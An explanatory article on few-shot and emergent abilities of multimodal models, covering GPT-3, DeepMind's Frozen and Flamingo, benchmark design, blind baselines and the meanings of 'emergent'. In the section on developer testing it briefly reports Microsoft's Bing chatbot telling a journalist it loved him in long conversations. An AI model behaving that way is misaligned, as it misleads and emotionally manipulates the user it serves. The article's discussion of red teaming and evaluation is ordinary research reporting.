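# Few-shot and emergent abilities in multimodal models that were not measured during development

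## What these models are trained on, what is measured, and what "emergent" means

A multimodal model is an AI system that works with more than one kind of data, most often text together with images or video. Developers train such models on prediction tasks, such as captioning a photograph, continuing a web page, or generating the next moments of a video. The finished models often have other abilities too, such as learning a new visual task from a few examples, holding a conversation about pictures, or working out where a photograph was taken. Developers did not always train for these abilities, and in some cases no test covered them until after the model's public release. The best-documented cases date from 2021 to 2026. They are hard to compare, partly because people use "emergent" and "unexpected" to mean different things.

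### From an image to the next word

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe a typical design with three parts. A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted vectors *Z*, followed by the user's question *q*, and treats both as if they were text. It produces the answer *a* one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

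$$p(a \mid Z, q) = \prod_{\ell} p(a_\ell \mid a_{<\ell}, Z, q)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the picture, the question and the answer so far. Captioning, counting and answering questions all use this same prediction, with different text before it. Lee and colleagues built a model whose encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a network), whose projector has 50 million and whose language model has 743 billion. They trained only the projector, so nearly all of the finished system's parameters came from a language model that had never received a picture.

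The training data pair images with text in several ways. The simplest is to give each image a caption. Interleaved data keep a web page's images in their original places in the text. Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations about images, written by another AI model.

### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a gardener wants to sort photographs of leaves. The prompt contains a photograph of a clean leaf labelled "healthy", one of a leaf with orange spots labelled "rust", and a third with no label. A capable model supplies the third label because it is the most likely next word. This is called in-context learning, in which the model does a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Each labelled picture is a "shot", so this is a two-shot prompt, and "few-shot" means any small number of examples. In a zero-shot prompt, the gardener gives no examples and just asks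 whether the leaf is healthy or has rust. Fine-tuning, an older method, changes the weights through further training, usually on thousands of labelled examples.

Published scores are not always based on these definitions. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a DeepMind vision-language model, calls a prompt zero-shot when it includes two text examples without their pictures. These examples still show the model what form the answer should take.

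### GPT-3 as the precedent

Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that a larger model absorbs more skills in training and should therefore be better at in-context learning. They also noted that a passage of training text sometimes contains several examples of the same small task, roughly as a few-shot prompt does.

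The results supported the hypothesis. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. It is less clear what the examples contributed. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage, but without examples it has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format show this, and accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several, though it fell to 72.5% with one. These examples seem mostly to have conveyed the format. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. The gardener's prompt has the same ambiguity, since a model trained on web text may well have learned about leaf rust already.

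OpenAI expected few-shot learning and measured it, but none of the nine groups of tests that Brown and colleagues used was for writing software. On 13 July 2020, about a month after OpenAI announced access to its new models, Sharif Shameem reported on Twitter that two samples had been enough to get GPT-3 to produce JSX, a notation for building web pages in JavaScript (post preserved by AIhub). A year later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman recalled that programming had caught people's imagination more than any other use, although "we didn't make the model to be good at coding at all" (quoted in TechTalks, *What to expect from OpenAI's Codex API*, 2021).

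In 2021 OpenAI introduced HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a solution counts only if it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that GPT-3 solved none of them, but also confirms that the model could write simple Python programs. If OpenAI had run HumanEval before releasing GPT-3, the score of zero might well have persuaded people that the model could not program.

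Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told a conference on generative AI that OpenAI had found abilities during training that it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build JavaScript websites. Amodei concluded that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before some of a model's abilities come to light, and worried that a developer could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. The Washington Post reported his remarks that week, on 17 February 2023, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

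The websites are better evidence than the Italian, which should not have been much of a surprise. Brown and colleagues had deliberately included more foreign-language text in GPT-3's training data than in GPT-2's, and even GPT-2 could translate a little French after training on only 10 megabytes of it. For the websites, Shameem's post fits Amodei's description, though the story does not name the user. But the discovery did not take a million people. OpenAI was still admitting users from a waitlist in the summer of 2020, and *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported tens of thousands of developers the following March. The variety of things people tried probably mattered more than the number of people. In the same announcement, OpenAI asked developers to help it uncover further capabilities of GPT-3.

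### What developers test, and what they cannot

A development benchmark is a test that developers use to choose a model's design. Its final score may be too high, because a team that tries twenty versions and keeps the best scorer is selecting partly for luck. A held-out benchmark is a test that the team runs only after the design is fixed. Alayrac and colleagues used 5 benchmarks to develop Flamingo and held out another 11, and they warn that the scores on the 5 may be biased.

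A benchmark with images also needs a blind baseline, which is the same test without the images, because a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. Lee and colleagues ran one on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, where random guessing would score 26.4%. Their model scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, so the images added 7.8 of the 45 points it scored above chance.

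Test questions can also leak into the training data, since both come from the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlap for GPT-3, but a bug in their filter left some of it in place. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect of the remaining overlap afterwards.

Safety tests check whether a model produces harmful output, such as dangerous instructions or abuse. In red teaming, people probe the model for harmful or unexpected behaviour with whatever prompts they can think of. The developer then reports the tests and the risks in a system card, a document that accompanies the released model. Red teaming is the most likely of these methods to reveal an ability that nobody had listed, because a benchmark, held-out or not, covers a task that somebody had already thought of. But a limited group does red teaming for a limited time.

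Models always have more uses than tests, because writing a test means thinking of the task, collecting questions and deciding what counts as a right answer, while a user only has to type. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei co-authored, made the argument a year before the conference remark. Because a model accepts any input, whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody supplies an input that calls for them. One of the paper's examples is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Its makers had fine-tuned the model for the game, but players could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers had seldom studied, and were surprised to find that larger models did better. They suggest that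 creators and users may be unaware of most of what a model can do. That may be true, but "most" is a guess, since nobody has a way of counting abilities.

Some tests come late because they are hard to build. Researchers needed almost a year after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Results can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Researchers discovered that asking already trained models to answer "step by step" could make them much better at mathematics. Elicitation means finding the prompt, format or tool that makes a model show an ability it has. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompt.

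Developers are still responsible for looking for behaviour they have not measured. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That overstates the difficulty, because the trouble arose in long conversations, which testers can also hold before a release.

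### Two meanings of "emergent"

One meaning of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where a whole, such as an ant colony, behaves in ways that are hard to predict from its parts. CSET points out that in this sense every ability of a neural network is emergent. People design the network's structure and training procedure, then find out what the result can do. The word becomes useful when it refers only to abilities nobody trained the model for, which can be called emergence without training.

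The other meaning concerns size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition, which is that an ability is emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. The usual example is three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of such sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the full 175-billion version got 80%. Researchers dispute whether jumps like this are real or result from how the answers are scored.

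The two meanings often appear together. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), for example, notes both that GPT-3 did tasks without explicit training for them and that the much smaller GPT-2 mostly could not. But an ability can also emerge with scale when developers are training for it. Wei and colleagues describe a method of fine-tuning models to follow instructions. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and began to help only at around 100 billion.

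Abilities that a model was not trained for also do not reliably emerge. Lee and colleagues trained their model on single images and then gave it questions that require comparing several. It scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them, and they conclude that comparison across images does not emerge from training on single ones. Their own figures suggest that this conclusion is too general. Nearly half of the model's responses to these questions contained no readable answer, so the score partly reflects a failure to answer in the required form. A different language model with the same kind of projector scored almost 9 points higher on the same questions with the images than without them.

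Emergence with scale is harder to establish because it requires running the same test on models of different sizes. Brown and colleagues could do this because they trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. A user who comes across an ability in a commercial product usually has only one model to test, and can show at most that it does something its developer never mentioned.

### Four questions for every case

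It helps to ask separately whether the developers trained for any such ability, whether they anticipated it, whether they measured it before release, and who found it. The answers differ even among GPT-3's abilities.

| Ability of GPT-3 | Trained for? | Anticipated? | Measured before release? | Who found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt | Not directly, though some training text has a similar form | Yes, as the hypothesis of Brown and colleagues | Yes | OpenAI |
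| Three-digit addition | Not directly | At least enough for OpenAI to test it | Yes | OpenAI |
| Simple Python programs | Not explicitly | No, according to Amodei | No test among the published results | OpenAI |
| Web pages in JavaScript | Not explicitly | No, according to Amodei | No test among the published results | A user |

Whether a model was trained for an ability is a matter of degree. Web text contains a good deal of code, so GPT-3 was trained to predict programs even though nobody set out to teach it programming. Similarly, a vision-language model trained on millions of illustrated pages may have been trained in abilities that nobody set out to teach it.

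An unmeasured ability is one that no test covered during development. Calling an ability unanticipated is a stronger claim, which requires the developers to have said they did not expect it. A missing benchmark is weak evidence for this, since a team may expect an ability and not test for it. Developers also publish only some of their tests, so "not measured" usually means that no measurement is public. For the same reason, the first person to post about an ability online may not have been the first to find it, since an employee may have found it earlier and not disclosed it.

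## Frozen (2021): a captioning model that learned from examples in its prompt

GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, but only if the task was in text. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a language model would keep this ability if it could also receive images (*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, 2021). They called their system Frozen because the language model's weights stayed fixed throughout. They trained it only to caption single images, then gave it prompts containing several images with questions and answers. It answered better with more examples, although a control experiment indicates that most of the improvement did not depend on the images.

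### Training an encoder through a fixed language model

Frozen's language model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Its vision encoder is a separate network that starts untrained. The encoder condenses an image into a single vector, and a further layer turns this into two vectors of 4,096 numbers each. These are the same length as the language model's word vectors, so an image takes up the space of two words. The team also tried one vector and four, but two worked best.

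For training they used Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of about three million images with captions. The two image vectors, $i_1$ and $i_2$, go into the language model first, followed by the caption $y$. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct caption:

$$\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{\ell} \log p_{\theta}(y_\ell \mid i_1, i_2, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the language model's weights and $\phi$ is the encoder's weights. Training changes only $\phi$. Suppose the image shows a small red boat and the language model gives the word "boat" a low probability. Training works backwards through the language model to find how the two image vectors would have to change to make "boat" more likely, then adjusts the encoder to move its vectors in that direction. Over many captions, the encoder learns to produce a pair of vectors that makes this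 particular language model describe the image.

Training on captions never required Frozen to handle two images at once or to answer a question. But its language model represents the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so a prompt can contain several images, placed anywhere. Frozen can therefore take a few-shot prompt that includes images, like the gardener's.

In one demonstration, the team showed Frozen a picture of an aeroplane followed by the words "This was invented by". It answered vaguely that an aerospace engineer had invented it. The team then added two examples before the question, a microscope with the name Zacharias Janssen and an early car with the name Henry Ford, and Frozen answered "the Wright brothers". Conceptual Captions replaces proper names with general words such as "person", so this fact must have come from the language model's earlier training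 on text. The examples seem to have shown that the answer should be a name. The team selected this demonstration after around five attempts to get past common failures such as repeating the prompt.

### Answering questions with and without the images

The main test was VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. Frozen had to write its own answers rather than choose from a list. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compared it with three altered versions, none of which had trained on VQAv2 questions.

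| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Blind baseline | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned on captions | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Whole system trained from scratch on captions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The blind baseline is a separately trained copy of Frozen for which the team blacked out every image. Because every input was the same black picture, its encoder could only learn one fixed pair of vectors that made captions in general more likely. This is a better control than deleting the images from the finished model's prompts, which would give the model a kind of input absent from its caption training. When the prompt asked which animal a photograph of a dog showed, the blind model's output was "it is a monkey" and Frozen's was "a dog".

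Between zero and four examples, Frozen gained 8.7 percentage points and the blind model gained 7.1, so about four fifths of the improvement was possible without seeing the images. That part probably came from learning the format, as with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, since captioning had not taught the model to give short answers. Frozen's lead over the blind model grew from 3.3 points to 4.9, so the images account for roughly 1.6 points of its gain. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both models learned the format equally well. With a single example, the lead shrank to 2.2 points.

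Tsimpoukelli and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that Frozen adapts both to the relationship between language and images and to the language of a new task. On VQAv2, the effect of adapting to the relationship between language and images is small. Frozen also scored far below the best systems of the time. When the team mixed some VQAv2 training questions into its caption data, Frozen scored 48.4% without examples in its prompt, while the specialised system Oscar scored 73.8%.

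Learning the expected format also explains much of what later models gained from examples on tests of this kind. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) tested six models on two sets of visual questions and one captioning test. On one set of questions, some models answered "I don't know" where the expected answer was "Unanswerable", and scored nothing. When a language model instead judged whether each answer had the right meaning, and a similar judge rated the captions, the benefit of examples almost disappeared.

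### Teaching the model a made-up word

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used invented words to test whether Frozen could learn something new from images, because a model already knows most of what a question-answering test covers. They took two categories of object from a standard image collection and randomly called one "dax" and the other "blicket", so Frozen could not know from its earlier training which word was right. The prompt showed pictures from both categories in turn, with captions such as "This is a dax", and ended with a new picture for the model to name.

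Frozen scored 54.1% with one picture of each category, 55.2% with three and 57.6% with five. Guessing between the two category names, "dax" and "blicket", would give 50%. Without images at test time, Frozen scored 45.3% in the five-picture version, which is below chance because it had to write the word itself and got no credit for any other answer. The images therefore helped, but not much. Removing the instruction "Answer with dax or blicket" from the start of the prompt had a far larger effect, lowering the one-picture score to 29.0%. ANIL, a method trained specifically for few-shot classification, reached 84.2% with five pictures.

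With five invented words to learn, Frozen scored about 22%, where guessing gives 20%, and the team accepted that this was beyond it.

The Frozen paper also reported that showing different pictures of a category helped more than repeating the same one. Its figures support this when the categories keep their real names, but not when they are given invented words. With invented words, repeating a single pair of pictures five more times gave 58.6%, slightly better than showing five different pairs.

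A harder version of the test gives better evidence of learning from images, even though the scores are lower. The prompt again introduced a dax and a blicket, but it ended with a scene containing both and a question such as "What is the dax made of?" Frozen's accuracy rose from 1.6% with no introductory pictures to 7.9% with five of each category, while the blind baseline's fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. The introductory captions contained no sample answers to copy, so Frozen's improvement is less likely to come from picking up the answer format.

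Later models have come close to a perfect score on the two-word test. Zong and colleagues report 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 98.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-4.1, using example pictures chosen to resemble the one being tested. The paper describes its version of the test as having five categories but compares its result with the published two-category scores.

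A high score may still mean only that a model can rename things it already recognises, since the pictures show ordinary categories. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create objects that do not exist. The five models they tested applied made-up names more readily to these than to familiar objects such as a chair. The models also kept applying the new names to altered objects after human judges had stopped. When shown pairs of completely different objects, one model, Qwen2-VL, answered in 30% of cases that both could have the same invented name.

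### Where the ability came from

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute Frozen's few-shot learning to its language model, which could already use examples in a prompt. The encoder extended this ability to images by converting them into inputs the language model could process like words. If this explanation is right, a vision-language model does not need to learn few-shot learning from images.

The comparisons in the VQAv2 table fit this account. The system trained from scratch saw only captions in training and answered no questions correctly. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has never seen a question would fail whether or not few-shot ability is inherited. The fine-tuned version is more informative. Its language model had the same text training as Frozen's and was then fine-tuned on captions, which should have helped it with images. But it scored lower than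 Frozen and gained less from four examples, 5.2 points against 8.7. With four examples, it also scored below the blind baseline. The team suggests that because captions are much scarcer than ordinary text, training on them damages the model's more general abilities.

The Frozen paper also compares two sizes of language model on OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 5.9% with no examples to 12.6% with four. With a 400-million-parameter model, it rose from 4.0% to 6.6%. Larger text models are better at learning from prompts, so an ability inherited from the text model should grow with its size. But larger models also know more facts, which OKVQA tests, so either difference could explain the larger gain. The blind baseline helps little here because it scored 7.2% with one example and exactly zero with four,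 which suggests that its output had broken down.

In *MetaVL*, Monajatipoor, Li and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether few-shot learning carries over from the language model to images. They built two versions of Frozen with the same small language model of 375 million parameters. For the second version, they first trained the language model on 142 text datasets, using prompts that contained examples, to improve its few-shot learning. Both versions were then trained on captions with the language model fixed. Given three examples from a visual question-answering test, the first scored 18.6% and the second 33.1%, nearly as much as a version of Frozen with a language model of 6 billion parameters. The training on text had therefore improved few-shot learning with images. Some of the benefit could again be a better grasp of answer formats, but the scoring reduced this effect by matching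 each answer to the closest one on a list.

Other researchers have looked for this inheritance inside the models. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave a text-only model pairs such as "persimmon" and "orange", which implied that the task was to name a food's colour. They then copied one internal vector from the end of these examples into the vision-language version of the same model while it processed a picture. The vector was its only indication of the task. Across six such tasks, the vision-language model Idefics2 answered 52% correctly with this vector and 51% with a vector from its own processing of the text examples. Repeating the most common answer from the examples gave 14%. Training on images had changed the language model in Idefics2, unlike the one in Frozen, but the text-only and vision-language versions still represented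 the tasks in much the same way.

The dax test has provided evidence about the mechanism. A language model contains many small components called attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Some of these, known as induction heads, find an earlier item that resembles the current one and copy the label that followed it, which is what the dax test requires. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest induction heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, were largely the same as those in its text-only predecessor. Switching off the top five lowered the vision-language model's score on the two-word test from 74% to 58%, close to chance. The experiment used only 50 questions, but it shows that a vision-language model can depend on components that developed for text.

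But a capable language model is not always enough. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes a system that, like Frozen, joined a fixed language model to images using data with one image at a time. Examples in the prompt did not improve its answers to visual questions. Its developers blamed the training data, from which the model could not learn how several images and texts relate. By then DeepMind had trained Frozen's successor, Flamingo, on web pages with many images. The difference between BLIP-2 and Frozen may be smaller than it seems, because a model that already answers in the expected format has much less to gain from examples.

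*VILA* (2023) compares training methods under more controlled conditions, using an average of scores on two question-answering and two captioning tests. A model trained on interleaved web pages improved from 68.7 with no examples to 70.9 with four. When the researchers cut the same pages into single pairs of image and text, adding examples lowered the score from 46.4 to 44.5. They also concluded that a model cannot learn from examples if its language model stays fixed while it first learns about images, but their results are less clear. A version whose language model stayed fixed throughout improved from 13.4 to 37.5 with examples, though it started very low and gained mostly on captions. The version that got worse with examples, from 66.8 to 57.6, had a language model that was fixed at first and then fine-tuned on visual tasks, so the fine-tuning may have been part of the problem.

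### How surprising was it?

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call Frozen's ability to learn new tasks from examples "surprising", but they had good reason to hope for it. They chose a language model with billions of parameters because earlier work had shown that text models of this size have "the key capacities we are interested in studying". They also represented position in a way that allowed several images in a prompt, which captioning did not require.

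Felix Hill, who co-wrote the Frozen paper, had already been looking for such an ability. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained in a simulated 3D world to learn names from a single example. After hearing "This is a dax" once, it could carry out the instruction "Put the dax on the bed". Unlike Frozen, that agent had a special memory and was trained on this kind of task.

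The surprise was therefore how little training the transfer needed. Frozen's developers did not train it for this ability directly, but the ability was not unanticipated in the sense of the previous section. They found and measured it themselves, partly with tests they built for the purpose. Hill describes the result more modestly on the project's web page, as extending "some of the fast-learning capacities" of language models to images.

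## Flamingo (2022): few-shot learning by design, dialogue about images without training for it

Frozen showed that a language model could use examples containing pictures, but only weakly. In April 2022 DeepMind presented Flamingo, a vision-language model more than ten times as large, designed to learn from such examples. With examples in its prompt, Flamingo beat specialised systems on several tests. It could also hold a conversation about a series of pictures, although DeepMind had not trained it to do so and never measured how well it did.

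### Letting images into a fixed language model

Flamingo brings images in through new layers inside its language model, whereas Frozen presented an image to its language model as two extra words. Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo in three sizes, the largest with 80 billion parameters. Of these, 70 billion belong to Chinchilla, a text-only model that DeepMind had already trained. The team kept Chinchilla's weights fixed, as Frozen's developers had done with their language model.

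An image first goes through two other networks. The vision encoder, with 435 million parameters, turns it into a grid of vectors. DeepMind trained the encoder separately to match web images with their descriptions, then fixed its weights too. The second network, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the grid into 64 vectors, each produced by a learned query that draws on the whole grid. This saves a lot of computation, since a video can yield thousands of vectors. The language model also always receives the same amount of visual input, from a small photograph or a long video.

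The new layers use cross-attention, an operation that lets the language model draw on the 64 vectors as it processes each word. If $h$ is the language model's internal representation of the text at some point and $X$ is the set of image vectors, the new layer computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(h, X)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. Because $\tanh(0) = 0$, the layer adds nothing at first, and Flamingo begins its training with exactly the same output as Chinchilla. As training moves $\alpha$ away from zero, the images gradually gain influence. When the team removed this gate, training became unstable and scores fell. In the largest model, a new block of layers comes before every seventh layer of Chinchilla, and these blocks account for about 10 billion parameters.

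The complete model gives a probability for any text $y$ that has images or videos $x$ placed within it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell}, x_{\leq \ell})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $x_{\leq \ell}$ is the set of images that come before token $\ell$. Each token therefore depends on the text and images before it.

However, Flamingo's cross-attention layers give each token direct access only to the most recent image. The gardener's prompt shows a healthy leaf, a leaf with rust and a third leaf to label. When Flamingo predicts the third label, it has direct access only to the third photograph. Information from the first two has to come through the words that followed them, which Chinchilla's own layers connect to all later words. A version with direct access to every earlier image performed worse, and the team suspects that it had trouble distinguishing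 the images.

Keeping Chinchilla's weights fixed also helped. When the team let the language model's weights change in a 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy on OKVQA, a test that requires outside knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 33.7%, while the score for describing videos hardly changed. In the Frozen experiments, fine-tuning the language model on captions had similarly made it worse at answering questions.

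### Web pages as training data

GPT-3 had acquired its few-shot ability from large amounts of web text. Alayrac and colleagues doubted that captions were varied enough to teach a model the same ability with images, and nobody had collected a suitable alternative. So they built MultiModal MassiveWeb (M3W) from about 43 million web pages, keeping the 185 million images in their original places among the text. They trained Flamingo on random stretches of 256 tokens from these pages, with at most five images in each.

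Text on a web page may refer to the picture above it or the one below, so for each page the team chose at random whether the text had access to the previous image or the next. The choice changed the overall score by about one point at most.

The text on a page may also have little to do with its pictures, so the team added three datasets in which the text matches more closely. One has 1.8 billion images with the short descriptions that websites attach to them, another has 312 million images with longer descriptions, and the third has 27 million short videos with captions. All the data came from the web, and nobody had labelled any of it for machine learning.

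To find out what each source contributed, the team retrained the 3-billion-parameter version without it and tested the result with four examples in the prompt. The overall score is the average of five test scores, each expressed as a percentage of the best published result from a fine-tuned system. Removing M3W lowered it from 70.7 to 53.4. The individual results show where the drop occurred. Scores in the two captioning columns measure how closely a caption matches those that people wrote, and they can exceed 100.

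| Training data | Captions for photographs (COCO) | Captions for videos (VATEX) | Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | Questions needing outside knowledge (OKVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86.5 | 53.4 | 55.8% | 42.1% |
| Without M3W | 54.1 | 23.5 | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| Without captioned images | 66.3 | 41.6 | 51.6% | 39.2% |
| M3W alone | 58.0 | 33.6 | 48.6% | 37.2% |

Flamingo's captioning performance fell the most when M3W was removed from its training data, even though only captions remained. Training on M3W alone even led to better captions for photographs than training on the three caption datasets together. The format of the test probably explains this, because a prompt with four examples contains five images, and a model trained on one image at a time has never had such an input. The earlier comparison in *VILA* also suggests this, since examples hurt performance instead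 of helping when web pages were cut into single pairs of image and text. But the Flamingo comparison used only prompts with four examples, so its figures cannot separate how well each version describes a picture from how well it handles a prompt with several pictures.

*MM1* (2024), a paper on a family of vision-language models from Apple, points out that a page of interleaved data, with several images and related passages, looks much like a few-shot prompt. This resemblance may be why training on interleaved data works. In Apple's experiments, interleaved data mainly improved few-shot scores, while captions mainly improved zero-shot ones. If this explanation is right, DeepMind indirectly trained Flamingo for few-shot learning by choosing data that resemble few-shot prompts, so the ability did not emerge without training in any strong sense.

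DeepMind did not release M3W, so other researchers built their own collections. *Multimodal C4* (2023) describes an open one with more than 100 million documents and 571 million images. Models trained on it used examples more effectively than models trained on single captions. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) compared finished models and found that additional examples helped those trained on interleaved data, such as Idefics2, but not those trained only on image-text pairs, such as LLaVA v1.5. That comparison is weaker evidence than a retraining experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

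Developers usually fine-tune a vision-language model on questions and instructions before releasing it, and this can also weaken its few-shot ability. *OmniCorpus* (2024), a paper on another large interleaved collection, reports much better few-shot scores but slightly lower zero-shot scores when the fine-tuning data included few-shot prompts.

*Beyond Captions* (2026) says this line of work shows consistent benefits over training on captions. This is truer of few-shot learning than of performance in general. Apple's next model, described in *MM1.5* (2024), used only 10% interleaved data, down from 45%, and much more plain text. After fine-tuning, it did better on most tasks, and its average on tests with several images fell by just 0.05 points. Its developers suspect that few-shot scores from before fine-tuning poorly predict how the finished model will perform. DeepMind had judged Flamingo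 by such scores, which suited a model meant to learn from its prompt but would have been less suitable for one meant to follow instructions.

### Sixteen tests, eleven of them held out

Alayrac and colleagues used five development benchmarks, which combine images or videos with language, to choose Flamingo's design. Two are the captioning tests in the table above, and the other three are VQAv2, OKVQA and MSVDQA, a set of questions about videos. The team divided each one into four non-overlapping parts: examples and questions for making decisions, and separate examples and questions for the final score. This prevented them from tuning the model to the questions used for the final score, but the design may still suit these five kinds of task unusually well.

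The 11 held-out benchmarks check for that. Some resemble the development benchmarks, while others test different abilities. TextVQA requires reading text in photographs, HatefulMemes requires judging whether a meme is hateful, NextQA asks about causes and the order of events in videos, and VisDial tests dialogue about images.

The team also avoided adjusting the prompt to each test, because such adjustments can act as a hidden form of training. Almost every test used one of two templates, one for questions and one for everything else. HatefulMemes was an exception, and its prompt had its own wording and included a transcript of the meme's text. To reduce the risk of training Flamingo on the test pictures, the team searched its caption datasets for similar images and removed them.

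With 32 examples in the prompt, the largest Flamingo beat the best published fine-tuned system on six of the 16 tests.

| Test | Role | Best fine-tuned system | Flamingo, no examples | Flamingo, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA (outside knowledge) | Development | 54.4 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MSVDQA (questions about videos) | Development | 47.9 | 35.6 | 52.3 |
| Flickr30K (captions for photographs) | Held out | 67.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
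| iVQA (questions about videos) | Held out | 35.4 | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| STAR (multiple-choice questions about videos) | Held out | 36.7 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| NextQA (causes and order of events) | Held out | 25.2 | 26.7 | 33.5 |

These successes do not seem to result from tuning to the development benchmarks. Flamingo beat the fine-tuned score on two of those five benchmarks and on four of the ten held-out tests that had one, which is the same proportion, though the numbers are small. The eleventh held-out test, RareAct, had no fine-tuned score.

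On iVQA, STAR and NextQA, Flamingo outperformed the fine-tuned systems even without example pictures, mostly because of its general training. The prompts for iVQA and NextQA did include Flamingo's usual two text examples, but these gave it far less to learn from than 32 pictures would.

The amount of labelled data its competitors had also mattered. The systems that Flamingo beat had each learned from about 6,000 to 46,000 examples, while fine-tuned systems with more than 100,000 stayed ahead. On VQAv2, the best of these had 444,000 examples and scored 80.2%, against Flamingo's 67.6%. But Flamingo also lost on TextVQA, where it scored 37.9% against 54.7% for a system trained on only about 20,000 examples.

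Flamingo scored 63.1% on VQAv2 with four examples, well above the 38.2% scored by Frozen, an earlier few-shot system. But Flamingo's main results include no blind baseline, so they do not show how much of its improvement from examples depended on the pictures. About four fifths of Frozen's improvement from examples did not depend on them.

### From five images in training to 32 in the prompt

Flamingo trained on sequences of at most five images, but it usually performed better with 32 examples than with four. This is partly because each word has direct access only to the latest image, so the new layers do the same job in a prompt with 32 images as on a page with two. Only the language model, Chinchilla, has to handle the greater length, and it had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

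Videos are a stronger example of an ability that goes beyond the training data. Flamingo trained on one captioned video at a time and never on text with several videos in it. It could still learn from a prompt containing many videos, and its accuracy on MSVDQA rose steadily as examples were added. Alayrac and colleagues remark on this result but do not explain it. Perhaps the model had learned from web pages how a series of pictures relates to the text around it, and could apply this to videos because the resampler converts both to the same form.

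The size of the benefit, and how soon it ran out, varied by test. In the table, a score of 50 on HatefulMemes is equivalent to random guessing.

| Test | No examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| VQAv2 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MSVDQA | 35.6 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 52.3 |
| HatefulMemes | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

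On OKVQA and HatefulMemes, nearly all the improvement came from the first four examples. The team reports that performance on its tests generally levels off quickly beyond 32 examples. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually continues to benefit from thousands of examples. Fine-tuning Flamingo on VQAv2 raised its score to 82.0%, higher than any earlier system's.

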